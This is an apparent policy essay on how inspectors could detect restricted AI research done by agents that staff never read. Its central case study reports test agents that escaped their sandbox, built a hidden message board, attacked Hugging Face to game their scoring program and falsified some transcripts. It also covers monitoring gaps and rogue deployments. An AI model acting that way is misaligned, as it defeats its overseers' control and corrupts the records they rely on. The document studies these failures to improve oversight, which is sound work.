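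How much the engineer misses depends on what she reads. She might have recognised the new method at once if she had opened the subagent's transcript, the stored record of its reasoning and actions. If she read only a weekly digest covering twenty such projects, she might not even remember that one of them involved training a model.

### How much work companies delegate

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on research done by AI agents in September 2026. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

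"Leads" here is a term from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The engineer's project would probably count as AL4. Anthropic puts more than 90% of its AI research and development at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured at AL5.

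Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to judge how much of the work that product does. The jump since February is probably too large to be only a grading error, but the exact 26% figure deserves less trust.

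The index also does not measure what people know. Work at AL4 would get the same grade whether its supervisor read every experiment or only the last page. How much the supervisor read matters more to an inspector than the difference between 26% and 40%.

OpenAI measured different things, so the two companies are not directly comparable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

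OpenAI's data on what its agents produce fits this description. The company sorted their output into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of runs also increased notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. If these figures are right, OpenAI staff will usually be able to tell an inspector what a project is for, but will have more trouble explaining what happened between choosing the project and reporting its results.

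They do still step in often. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully. Over the previous six months, more than half of these had needed at least one human intervention. An engineer who steps in must have looked at something, but she may have fixed a broken tool or answered a question without reading the experiments. And up to half of the successful tasks of this length needed no intervention at all. (OpenAI used an AI system to classify the sessions and left out those whose outcome was uncertain, so these proportions are rough too.)

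Researchers expect people to move further from the details. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up people's work, then handles parts of the research while people set the high-level direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. One professor predicted that at the last stage people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so those with strong views may be over-represented.

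OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could choose what to study and run the experiments with less help and oversight from people. Inspectors could then no longer assume that a person chose each project's aim. The engineer in the example knew why her agents were running experiments because she had asked for cheaper answers. If an agent had chosen the question, she might have known only that there was a research budget.

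### How much of the agents' work anyone reads

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. At the August ratio, a researcher who spent the whole day watching agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. Researchers also have other things to do, and an agent can write much faster than a person can read. Some researchers have several agents running at once, including subagents they did not start.

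The ratio is an average over everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Use is also uneven. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. Heavy users are likely to know the least about any one of their agents, and they might be responsible for a large share of the experiments.

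Code review gives a second person a chance to notice something. At Anthropic, people's capacity to review code has become the constraint as Claude produces more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is mildly good news for inspectors, because review would not hold up the work unless people were still doing a lot of it. But it also puts pressure on reviewers to skim, or to let another agent do the review. Review would not have helped much in the engineer's project anyway, since the colleague saw only the 300 lines going into the service. Reviewers have no reason to look at the code for an experiment that agents run once and throw away.

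The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, people still control the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then be responsible for at least as much work as 100 people do now. A manager with 100 human staff does not know in detail what each of them did last week, but she can ask them, and so can an inspector.

Staff may also hear less about one another's projects when they take questions to agents instead of colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken up the questions. OpenAI presents the shift to agents as a gain in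 efficiency, and researchers do get answers faster, but it also removes a common way for people outside a project to find out about it.

Companies use other AI systems to monitor the agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent could take it, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examined the agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week, or one in 2,000, went to a person.

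People at Anthropic read more than 50 transcripts a week because researchers look at what their own agents are doing. But hardly anybody outside the team that started an agent will see its work unless the monitors flag it as dangerous. The monitors look for threats, and they may not flag a subagent that finds a cheaper way to train a small model.

Agents could even be running without anyone knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months. The four companies took part voluntarily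 and could redact what they had shared, and METR says it sometimes held back unflattering claims it could not firmly defend.

Inspectors might ask staff how much of their research is done by agents. Anthropic used a staff survey in the research section of a risk report in February. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. Inspectors might learn more by asking for a specific account of a recent day's experiments than by asking for a general impression, but only if the interviewee knows what happened that day.

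A company could require that someone on staff always knows what research its agents are doing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as agents take over the work. It also recommends tools to detect agents starting unauthorised training runs. It suggests that governments interview technical staff to keep up with the risks, and staff could tell them more if developers followed the first recommendation. However, a cheaper training method found in a side experiment might not seem safety-critical until someone tries it on a large model.

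### When OpenAI's staff learned what its agents had done

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, is a rare case in which outsiders can compare what agents did with what OpenAI staff knew at the time. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed the agents' actions.

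The dates below come from that post and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note asking others for a file, which began an unauthorised message board | Probably nothing |
| Late May | They exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One team saw an agent doing this |
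| 27 June | They used the board during a cybersecurity test | Staff answering an alert found the board, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | They overloaded an internal service until it failed | Security leaders knew of a break-in, but not of the board or what the messages meant |
| 11–13 July | They attacked Hugging Face | Apparently nothing |
| 17 July | They were trying to get further into OpenAI's own systems | Staff knew from Hugging Face's announcement of the previous day that someone had attacked it |
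| 19 July | They gained control of part of those systems | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | | Staff connected it to the attack on Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to find out that its own agents were probably responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The employee who made that enquiry could have sincerely told an inspector that OpenAI might be a victim. OpenAI's staff needed outside evidence to connect the agents to the attack. They found login credentials that the agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation.

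But several people at OpenAI had known important facts for weeks. An inspector who happened to interview the right team at the end of May could have learned that agents were passing messages and getting onto the internet without permission. The staff who answered the alert on 27 June could have told her about the message board. The leaders who handled the failure on 5 July knew less about the board than some of their staff did, so interviews with senior staff, which did best in the earlier calculation, would have been a poor choice here. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

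This suggests that inspectors should interview the people who watch training runs and answer alerts at night, even if they are junior. They may have seen part of a problem without understanding it, much as the operators at Oak Ridge noticed their bobby pins flying. An inspector who heard in June that agents were leaving each other notes might have asked what the notes were about.

Nearly all of the timeline comes from OpenAI, which is a weakness. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. OpenAI had reasons to choose its words carefully, because Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. But the company is unlikely to have invented the late May sighting or the alert of 27 June, since both make it look worse.

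Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's cases went back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, more than three months after the first, but its staff may have known earlier, so that gap is only an upper limit on how long they were unaware.

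### What investigators recovered from stored records

The people who started OpenAI's test knew it was meant to measure how many security exercises the agents could solve. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how far the agents departed from that aim. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible exercises, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked.

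The agents also gave one another work. One of them organised several large projects, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received assignments traceable to it. Agents that received its instructions often passed parts of the work to others. An employee who had read the original request on 12 July would have learned very little about what such an agent was doing.

Nobody could have followed all this as it happened. One person spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages would need almost five working weeks to read them, and by then the attack would have been over for a month. The investigators had the same difficulty afterwards. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and they had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. (OpenAI later suspected three of its staff of leaking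 to one of these investigators, Ryan Greenblatt.)

Yet the investigators worked out most of what had happened, because OpenAI had kept the messages and transcripts. They used a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also searched millions of records from past training and test runs and found that agents had been behaving in similar ways for some time. Recorded reasoning gives inspectors one advantage they lack with people, who rarely write down their reasoning at every step and may not remember it a month later.

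METR says the records still missed a small part of the agents' communication and activity. OpenAI's first set of transcripts also had gaps, and the company supplied a fuller set in mid-August after the investigators pointed this out. Some agents had also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. An inspector who relied on transcripts would need some way to tell whether they were complete and genuine, and the staff who stored them would be obvious people to ask.

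OpenAI also wanted to know what had happened. It invited the investigators in and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, although it limited what they could examine and publish. A company hiding a project like Heron would have good reason to keep fewer records, or to delete them before anyone asked. The July incident shows what inspectors can recover from a company that cooperates. Whether they could recover as much from a violator depends on record-keeping rules and how well anyone could enforce them.

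Better monitoring might have shortened the delay. OpenAI says the automated review in its products, which it did not use in the test, would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It has since put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning.

But restricted research would be much harder to notice than an attack. OpenAI's staff started looking because a service failed or an alarm went off. The engineer's agents did nothing that would cause either. They used the chips they were allowed to, finished the task and reported that it had gone well. A new training method could sit in their folders for months before a person found it.

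To benefit from the method, though, the company would need somebody to notice it and apply it to a larger model. A colleague who trains those models might see the 22% saving and ask how the engineer's agents had achieved it. Once he had read the transcript, at least one person at the company could no longer truthfully tell an inspector that he knew of no restricted research.

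## Whether a company could keep its staff ignorant on purpose

The engineer never learned of her agents' new training method because she was busy. A company could try to keep staff ignorant on purpose by organising its work so that the people inspectors are likely to interview never find out about restricted research. Those people could honestly say they didn't know about it, but whoever organised the work this way would know. Whether a company would try this depends on whether the benefits of extra secrecy outweigh the drawbacks, including how a court might later judge the arrangement.

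### Why it might pay

AI companies already keep training methods and model designs from many of their own staff to protect them from spies and rivals, so a closed project is not in itself a warning sign. An agreement could give companies more reasons for secrecy. Scher's catalogue includes measures to stop existing algorithms and data from spreading, and he notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. The obvious way to secure them is to tell fewer people. He also suggests that high-risk researchers might have to work in secured rooms without personal devices. A company that moves its researchers into such rooms soon after a treaty takes effect may therefore be complying with it.

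Research agents remove another obstacle, because a company can start 20 of them without approaching anyone who might refuse and then talk.

The reward for cheating could be large. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the companies furthest ahead in automating AI research use that lead to get further ahead. They also think some systems may only ever be used inside the company. A company could then profit from a forbidden method without selling anything outsiders could test. Stix and colleagues were writing about open competition, though. An agreement that held every company back would reduce the fear of losing to a rival, but it would also increase the advantage of being the only one cheating.

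Suppose a cheaper training method is worth $100 million to a company, and the penalty for developing it is $1 billion. The first figure is the value Amodei put on some AI secrets, and the second is made up. In the earlier calculation, 50 random interviews had about a 45% chance of exposing a project that 40 people knew about, and a 7% chance if only five knew. The expected penalty is then about $450 million for the 40-person project and $73 million for the five-person one. A company that cared only about money would start the smaller project but not the larger one.

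Governments could threaten a heavier penalty for companies that hid the work from their own staff, but it would have to be more than six times as large to cancel the advantage of the smaller group. Choosing better interviewees would achieve more. If three of the five people on the project were among the 30 targeted interviewees, the interviews had a 66% chance of exposing it, and that alone raises the expected penalty to about $660 million.

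The sum leaves out leaks in later years and the fear of prison. Scher thinks the penalties for restricted research could plausibly include prison sentences, which executives would have to serve personally.

### How visible a small project would be

A five-person project is realistic only if useful research fits on a few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the main evidence. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of the innovations.

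The transformer needed far less than this. Its inventors' published experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. A single H100 at its full rated speed could repeat them in about 11 hours. The smallest training run that would need approval under the draft treaty would take 250 times as many operations.

Other innovations needed many chips but hardly any computation. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many chips during training, required hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, though its developers ran it only briefly. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible computation. Inspectors who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed those nine, but counting chips might have revealed some of them.

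Barnett counted only published experiments, so the full research, including failed attempts, took more computing power than his figures show, but researchers who were short of chips could probably have managed with less. He could not include the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose staff inspectors would particularly want to interview.

The speed of the hardware used for each innovation also roughly doubled every year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, more than 60 times the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters. But the researchers had plenty of chips, so this trend doesn't show how many they needed.

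Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable", meaning he knows of no way to reliably find every such cluster in the world. Inspectors at a declared company at least know which building to visit, but they could easily overlook eight chips among the many thousands there.

The company would have more trouble when it wanted to find out whether the method worked. Only some of the papers in Barnett's catalogue include tests at large scale. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on how much computing power the training run uses. To measure how much a method helps, the company would therefore need chips that other teams want, engineers who can manage a large run, and an explanation for any improvement. More people would then have reason to ask questions.

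A company could therefore probably keep its staff ignorant of the early research, but it would be harder to hide the stage at which the research becomes valuable. It is uncertain how much protection this gives because, as Scher notes, nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power limits AI research.

### What would work against the company

A company that deliberately keeps its staff ignorant can reduce the number of witnesses to a handful, but not to zero. Even if AI agents do the research, someone must decide to break the agreement, and whoever chooses which staff to keep ignorant must know what is being hidden from them.

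Secrecy also makes the work worse. Scher points out that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. A team that wrote less down would forget what it had tried. Specialists are less useful without the facts, as managers at Oak Ridge found when their workers handled uranium solution without knowing the danger. Lawyers who don't know about a project can't warn the company about it.

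Staff may notice unexplained chips or spending, or improvements in the company's models. Under an agreement that limited both chips and research, a sudden improvement in a model would need an explanation, and Scher proposes that outsiders test models for such gains. He warns that the tests could only give grounds for further investigation. Researchers cannot yet predict well how much a given change in training will improve a model, and some models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Engineers who use a model every day might also notice an improvement, but they could often attribute it to lawful causes.

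An employee with a suspicion could have a strong financial reason to report it. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. It pays informants 10–30% of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At those rates, the hypothetical $1 billion penalty would earn an informant $100 million to $300 million, which is at least as much as the method was worth to the company.

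Keeping staff ignorant protects a company while a project is hidden, but it could also hurt the company if the project leaks years later. Records of who was not allowed to know may then be evidence that somebody understood exactly what there was to hide.

### Wilful blindness in American law

American courts have long dealt with people who arrange not to know things. The U.S. Supreme Court decided one such case in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer that SEB had made for a foreign market, so it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features, then hired a lawyer to check whether it had the right to sell its fryer, without telling him that the fryer was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter saying the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

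An inspector who interviewed that lawyer would have heard a sincere denial based on real research. But the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha eight to one, and the lawyer's ignorance was part of the evidence. According to the law firm Finnegan, the Court concluded that Pentalpha could only have kept him uninformed to maintain plausible deniability.

The Court set two conditions for wilful blindness, one about belief and one about action. The table compares wilful blindness with related states of mind, using hypothetical managers whose research agents have found a forbidden training method.

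| State of mind | What it requires | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing the fact | Has read about the method in a transcript |
| Wilful blindness | Believing the fact highly probable and acting to avoid confirming it | Thinks the agents have probably found one and orders staff not to tell him |
| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk | Knows they might find one and lets them run unchecked |
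| Negligence | Failing to know of a risk one should have known about | Has never thought about it |

The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Court had never before held that wilful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. It adds that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

But the conditions are strict, and the busy engineer meets neither because she suspected nothing. An executive who leaves agents' work unread because reading it takes time might be reckless at most. An agreement that punished only knowledge and wilful blindness would punish neither the engineer nor the executive, even though their companies had done restricted research.

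### When each employee knows a part

Wilful blindness is about what one person believes. *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), a decision by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, deals with knowledge spread among a company's employees. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing one teller several cheques, each for less than that amount. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the Bank of New England reported none of these until after it received a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted the bank and acquitted two former head tellers tried with it.

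The trial judge had told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew through their work, so if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction, writing that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee put the information together.

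At the company behind Heron, combining what employees know might still not be enough. Even together, the technician who sees Heron's nightly bookings and the programmer who wrote its data routine don't know that anyone is developing a training method. If the missing information is only in an AI agent's transcript, the bank case gives no clear answer, because that case concerned what human employees knew.

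To convict the bank, the jurors had to find that, besides having knowledge, it had wilfully failed to report. The judge allowed them to find wilfulness either in one employee or in the bank's "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties, and they heard evidence of both. A former teller testified that one head teller had knowingly left a withdrawal unreported because McDonough was a good customer. Other staff had guessed that he was a bookmaker, and an internal memo concluded that anyone managing the branch must have known something strange was going on.

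Later courts have mostly refused to find a guilty intention by combining what different employees innocently knew. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives the example of an employee who certifies to the government that her company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. A colleague knows of a conflict but has never heard of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, although neither employee has lied. A court might accept that the company knew about both the conflict and the certificate, but would probably not find that it intended to deceive anyone.

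In 2015 a judge let charges stand against the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, although prosecutors had told the grand jury to consider the actions of all the company's employees. At trial, however, the judge told jurors they had to find at least one particular employee who had acted wilfully. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a law review article, describes the collective knowledge doctrine as widely adopted but relatively little used. Prosecutors may now use it even less. In June 2025 Galeotti, who led the Justice Department's Criminal Division, spoke of focusing on individuals' misconduct "rather than collective knowledge theories".

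Courts are less lenient toward companies that build compartments in order not to know. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected collective knowledge in a civil fraud case against a government contractor. But the National Law Review reports that the court still allowed a claimant to show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by proving that the contractor's structure had prevented it from learning that its claims were false. Nyquist and colleagues, who advise companies and welcome limits on corporate liability, still warn companies not to appear to take advantage of divisions between departments.

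### What these rules would mean for an agreement

A treaty's drafters would not have to follow American law. According to Scher, the draft treaty requires each party to prohibit and prevent restricted research but does not specify enforcement in detail. If a country's courts could punish a company only after finding a guilty individual, they might be unable to punish one where AI agents did the work and each employee knew only a harmless part of it.

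The drafters could punish companies for restricted research no matter what anyone knew, so that ignorance would be no defence. But this would also punish a company whose agent strayed into restricted research while carrying out a lawful request to cut costs. A company that discovered such a mistake would have a reason to hide it, unless reporting it brought a lighter penalty.

They could also punish a failure to register research. Scher suggests that companies submit plans to inspectors before starting any work close to the forbidden categories. He thinks this may reduce plausible deniability, because bypassing the register would be a flagrant violation. Inspectors could then act without proving what anyone believed about the research. The busy engineer would still be a problem, since she would have registered her plan to make answers cheaper in good faith.

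A state that promised to prevent restricted research would break its promise if it banned the work and then avoided looking for it. Other governments would still want to know whether it had been complicit before deciding how to respond. If they treated the state as knowing everything its officials knew, they would sometimes blame it for clues that a customs office and an electricity regulator had each failed to recognise. If they demanded proof that a minister knew, governments would have a reason to keep their ministers uninformed. The test for wilful blindness would avoid both problems, but outsiders could rarely prove what a minister had believed.

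### Telling ordinary secrecy from arranged ignorance

Inspectors can look for restricted research without proving that anyone intended it. Signs that a company kept its staff ignorant on purpose would mainly help them decide where to look harder.

The most useful sign is probably whom a company leaves out. Ordinary secrecy keeps information from rivals and from staff who can do their jobs without it, but Pentalpha withheld information that a man needed to do his job properly. At an AI company, the equivalent might be a compliance officer who signs declarations to inspectors but is not allowed to ask about certain projects. The company could hardly defend this as need-to-know, because her job requires her to know about those projects.

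A company with an ordinary compartment should also be able to name someone who knows what is in it and can answer for it, perhaps only to an inspector who is allowed to hear trade secrets. If every manager refers the inspector to another manager, she has some evidence that the compartment may not be an ordinary one, even though nobody has lied to her.

The jurors in the bank case had to consider how the bank had taught its staff the rules, checked that they followed them and responded to new information. An inspector could similarly ask what happened the last time someone raised a concern about a closed project. If the company took away that person's access without investigating the concern, that would be some evidence that it wanted to keep its staff ignorant. The date of a new restriction is weaker evidence, since an honest company might also tighten its security when an agreement begins.

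These signs would not always be present. A company may have set up a compartment years before the agreement to protect a commercial secret, and could later use it for restricted research without changing any rules. A company that leaves its agents' transcripts unread to save time behaves the same way as one that wants to avoid knowing what is in them. If its competitors also leave transcripts unread, inspectors cannot call the practice unusual. If five trusted people hide a small project well, their colleagues will have no suspicions to report, and the compliance officer may have been free to ask about everything she had heard of.

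## Questions and records that make up for what individuals do not know

Staff who suspect nothing may still know facts about a hidden project. The technician who allocates chips knows which machines Heron books every night, although he sees nothing odd in the bookings. An inspector would learn more by asking him what he has seen than by asking whether he knows of restricted research, because he can't draw that conclusion himself. She can then compare his answer with other people's answers and with the company's records.

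### Questions an unwitting person can answer

The questions below don't require anyone to understand a project or to judge whether it is legal.

| Question | Who might know | What to request next |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects can't you open? | Programmers, security staff | Access lists |
| Who gave those machines to that project? | People who allocate chips | Booking logs |
| Which improvements reached you without an explanation? | Engineers who run the models | Training code |
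| Which agents did you direct last week, and where are their logs? | Anyone who uses agents | Transcripts and deletion settings |

A programmer can often name a repository that she isn't allowed to open. Security staff may be able to list every closed project without knowing what any of them is for.

The question about agents suits the busy engineer who asked her agents for cheaper answers. She could say that they had trained a small model on Tuesday night, and where they had stored the transcripts. The inspector should also ask who can edit or delete those transcripts. In an October 2026 post in its *Updates*, the nonprofit METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools used to observe these systems as critical security infrastructure.

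Some companies already ask their own engineers open-ended questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the chipmaker Nvidia describes interviewing engineering teams, alongside its formal tests, to pick up early warning signs of risk. Its engineers presumably talk more freely to a colleague than to a treaty inspector.

A violator would learn the inspectors' questions after one round and could prepare harmless answers. However, it would have to coach people who don't know there is anything to hide, and some of them might wonder why.

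### Four answers about one project

Suppose an inspector visits the company behind Heron and interviews four people, none of whom is witting.

- A programmer says that a repository she can't open uses her routine for moving data between chips.
- The technician says that Heron has booked the same machines every night since April, with the approval of the head of customer products.
- An engineer who runs the customer service says that a smaller model arrived in June. It works as well as the old one, and nobody has told him how the company trained it.
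- A storage administrator says she keeps agents' transcripts for a year, except for one group's, which she deletes after a week. The head of customer products asked her to.

All four answers are true, and none would worry the person who gave it. Together they suggest that a closed team has been using agents and chips to train a model and keeping few records. The inspector finds no such project in the company's declarations.

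But the company might be preparing a translation app with a phone maker. It would have closed the repository to keep the app secret, booked the machines at night because customers use them less then, and licensed the small model from a supplier. The agents' transcripts would contain the phone maker's plans, so the contract would require the company to delete the transcripts after a week. The inspector would hear the same four answers even though the company had broken no promise about research.

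One secret app would explain all four answers, so she could easily make too much of them by treating them as independent evidence. Suppose she starts with a 20% suspicion and thinks each answer is twice as likely at a violator as at a law-abiding company. Four independent answers would together be 16 times as likely at a violator and should raise her suspicion to 80%. Because these answers aren't independent, her suspicion should rise by less.

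A better method is to ask how often the whole pattern occurs among violators and among law-abiding companies. In an example with invented rates, inspectors would find it at half of violators and at one in ten law-abiding companies. Among 1,000 companies, 200 of them violators, they would find it at 100 violators and 80 others, so the probability that a company with the pattern is a violator would be about 56%, up from 20% for any company. If three in ten law-abiding companies showed the pattern because they had a secret product like this one, the probability would rise only to 29%. In either case, the inspector has a reason to request records but too little evidence for an accusation.

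The records could show which of the two explanations is right. If the company licensed the small model, it should have a contract and an invoice, which the supplier can confirm. If it trained the model itself, the booking log gives an upper limit on the number of operations it used on those machines. A limit far below what known methods need would be hard to explain without a new method or undeclared chips. The company could forge an invoice, but it would need the supplier's help, which would make someone there another potential witness.

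### Whom to ask

The inspector in the example was lucky to meet those four people. Suppose a different ten of the company's 1,000 staff could have given each of the four answers. Fifty random interviews would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one answer, but less than a 3% chance of producing all four. Inspectors should therefore use each answer to choose the next interviewee. The technician's answer leads to the head of customer products, and then to everyone he has given an unusual instruction.

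Senior staff are worth interviewing even though they may have the most to lose. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, at least a third of whom were executives. That is a large share, because most of the cases involved organisations with more than 10,000 employees, where executives are a small minority. Beri and Baker suggest that executives have the most access to information. Complicity doesn't always keep people quiet, since between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing themselves.

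At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing before they reported it. But the sample includes only well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so it doesn't show that people with partial knowledge are of little use to inspectors. A clerk who noticed one strange invoice would rarely become a well-known whistleblower. Inspectors have a reason to go and ask people like her because they may seldom expose anything by themselves.

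Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, although at least 83% eventually went outside it. Inspectors should therefore interview the managers, lawyers and compliance staff who receive complaints. They could ask these staff whether they have received a concern about a project that they were unable to look into.

Regular interviews would also show what has changed. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend that a US government agency interview researchers at the top three to five AI developers, perhaps every month, about the most impressive and most worrying capabilities, how much AI is speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture. The purpose is early warning of threats to national security, but the same schedule could serve a treaty. A programmer who lost access to a repository between March and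 April might not think to mention it unless inspectors interviewed her in both months.

Time would limit how many people inspectors could interview. Field and colleagues spent 40 to 60 minutes on each interview with AI researchers. At 50 minutes each, monthly interviews with all 1,000 staff would take more than five inspectors working full time, with no time left to check what they heard. Inspectors could hold monthly interviews with the people who handle chips, access and agents, and interview everyone else less often.

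Field and colleagues began each interview by explaining how they would keep it anonymous. An inspector could promise the same, but if only one technician sees the bookings, his employer will guess who mentioned them. The inspector could protect him by requesting the booking logs for every project, not just Heron's.

### Questioning the company as one witness

American civil courts use Rule 30(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to deal with managers who each refer a question to somebody else. A party to a lawsuit can name an organisation as the witness and describe the topics it wants to ask about. The organisation must then choose one or more people to testify for it. They must give the information known or reasonably available to the organisation, even if they knew none of it beforehand.

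The advisory committee that proposed the rule in 1970 wanted to curb what it called "bandying". Lawyers would question a company's officers in turn, and each would deny knowing facts that other people in the company clearly knew.

Under a treaty with a similar rule, the inspector could give the company behind Heron a topic such as "all model training on these machines since April". The witness would have to read the booking log, find out who used the machines and ask them what they did. She could not answer that she works in another department. The rule could also help with work that no person followed, because an unread transcript is still available to the company. The treaty would need to define how much reading is reasonable, since agents can produce far more text than one person could read, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

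The rule's weakness is that the company chooses and prepares the witness. The Heron team could tell her that the machines were running tests for a new app, and she would repeat this as sincerely as an Oak Ridge operator describing her gasoline catalyst. The company also learns the topics in advance, so it has time to tidy its records.

Inspectors could reduce this risk by asking how the witness prepared. If she read only a summary the Heron team wrote for her, her testimony is worth little more than the team's own word. Inspectors could ask to see the original records and interview some of the people she consulted. Rule 30(b)(6) lets lawyers question individual employees as well, and a treaty should let inspectors do the same, because the technician's account is useful only if the company hasn't prepared him too.

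### Signatures, training, records and software

Scher proposes several other measures for declared organisations, and they make up for different kinds of ignorance.

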